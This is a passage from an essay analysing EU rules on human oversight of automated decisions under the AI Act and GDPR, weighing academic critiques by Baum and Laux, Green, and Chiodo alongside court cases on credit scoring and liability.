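Most of these requirements are not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to an amendment postponing them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI that is part of a regulated product, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

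Some systems also fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes military systems, so it would not apply to Maven. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so Article 14 would probably not cover a European system like Robodebt, even after 2027. Article 22 would still apply, since it covers any automated processing of personal data.

### Is being present the same as overseeing?

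Baum and Laux compare the two laws by distinguishing a person in the loop, who acts as a gate, from a person on the loop, who acts as a switch. They call the first role *constitutive* and the second *corrective*. In their view, the wording of Article 22 concerns whether a person was part of the decision, while that of Article 14 concerns whether a person could effectively correct it. A well-prepared supervisor who doesn't approve any outputs may protect people better than someone who approves every output without thinking, which satisfies a simple test of presence but isn't oversight.

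This is a useful warning against treating a signature as proof of oversight. It somewhat understates what Article 22 requires, since the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam court already required more than a person's presence. It also fits the AI Act imperfectly. Baum and Laux classify all human oversight as corrective, but the two-person check in Article 14 is a gate, because nobody may act on a match until both people confirm it. They say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so the check doesn't refute their classification, but a company could not use the classification as a guide to compliance.

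The distinction is most helpful where one person has both roles. A loan officer who decides each application with the help of a score is a gate. The same officer may also be responsible for noticing when the scoring system goes wrong, but is badly placed to do so. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing. Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer who looks for patterns across many cases, and software that shows officers when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

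They also describe *anticipatory* oversight, in which a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on the results. For example, a bank could forbid automatic refusals for applicants with short credit histories, so nobody would have to be alert when such an application arrives. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protected its customers in the same way.

### Green's case against oversight rules

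Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In the 2022 journal version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and may introduce biases of their own.

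If that is right, an oversight rule makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The rule also shifts blame from the company that built the system and the managers who bought it to the official who uses it, making that official a moral crumple zone. Htin argues similarly in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who mandates a task people can't reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty.

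The AI Act partly avoids the second problem, because its duties fall on providers and deployers rather than the individual overseer. If nobody could have overseen the system, the companies are in breach. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the loan officer.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the agency's case before it could go ahead. The AI Act requires less. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to show that those measures work.

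One objection to Green's proposal is that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than officials. Nobody requires an agency to prove that its staff make good decisions unaided, and a long approval process could keep a poor manual system in use. Trial results may also not carry over to a busy office. A fair test would compare the algorithm and its overseers with current practice, under realistic time pressure. Even a modest requirement could have helped in Australia by making Robodebt's designers publish their use of income averaging before they sent the first letter.

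### What people can do with these rights in court

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a legal duty is valuable even when overseers miss many errors, because it gives people something to enforce. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used in her case, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, as the German credit agency SCHUFA had when it refused to reveal its weights, it had to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much to disclose.

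The Lokken case can continue without such a law only because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that humans would make decisions. A general legal duty gives similar protection to people whose contracts don't include that promise.

Records are just as important. Records of how quickly Cigna's doctors signed denials were much stronger evidence than any patient's suspicion. But six months is a short time to keep logs. Van Terheyden won his appeal against Cigna seven months after his blood test, and more than five years passed between OQ's complaint and the Court of Justice's ruling. The Act also doesn't generally require the log to show what the overseer did. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

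The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier to prove. Courts must presume that an AI system caused the harm if its complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the victim shows that a causal link is likely. Htin slightly overstates the rule by leaving out the second condition. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it doesn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

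The reply to Green is therefore partly right. Rights and records help people who discover a wrong decision and have the means to fight it. They do little for everyone else, and a claimant who wins may only get another review by the same ineffective method. This is a reason to have both Green's test and legal rights, because the test could keep bad systems out of use and the rights could expose those that get through.

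### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to favour longer exchanges between person and machine, but claim that these make a trade-off "unavoidable". Although the extra questions make the result easier to explain, each answer is another possible cause of a mistake, which makes responsibility harder to assign. If a person only approves the result at the end, they argue, that person's contribution is easy to identify but the rest of the process is opaque.

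The paper argues for a trade-off between explainability and responsibility but doesn't prove it. Its mathematics compares what a program can compute with one human answer and with many. A proof would need to define measures of explainability and responsibility, then show that one can't rise without the other falling. The paper defines neither measure.

In their own model, good records could help because the program is deterministic between questions, so an investigator with a full log can change one answer and run it again. Suppose a loan program asks whether an applicant's income is documented and whether their job is permanent, and approves the loan only if both answers are yes. Staff wrongly answer no to both. Changing either answer alone still produces a refusal, so neither mistake made the difference. If two clerks gave one answer each, both can say that the applicant would have been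 refused anyway. If one clerk gave both answers, responsibility is still clear, so the difficulty in this example comes from dividing the work between people, not from the number of questions.

Even with records, a rerun with a changed answer may lead the program to a question that nobody was asked at the time, and the investigator would have to guess the reply. Chiodo and colleagues make the related point that each question also changes how the person sees the case. If the system is a language model, the log must also record the version and any random choices, or the rerun may differ for reasons unrelated to the changed answer.

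The other half of the claim is weaker, because a single approval shows only who acted last, not who was responsible. Chiodo and colleagues' own account of the 2019 Notre-Dame fire is a counterexample. They classify the cathedral's alarm system as endpoint action, in which a human makes one decision at the end. The alarm message did not give the fire's exact location. An unsupervised employee on his third day sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not pick up. Staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alert. The system was simple and every step is easy to explain, yet responsibility is spread among the people who designed the alarm, trained the staff and responded to the alert.

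Making organisations liable would remove much of the problem for victims. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers exposed by several employers could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. The courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, in some cases in proportion to the length of exposure. Parliament then let victims claim the full amount from one employer, which could recover shares from the others.

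The GDPR already contains a similar rule. When several organisations are responsible for damage caused by the same unlawful processing, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. An applicant harmed by an unlawful credit decision would not have to work out how fault was divided among the agency, the bank and a particular clerk. The companies could dispute that among themselves. An employer deciding whether to discipline the clerk would still need to know what the clerk saw and could have changed, but the applicant could be compensated before that was established.
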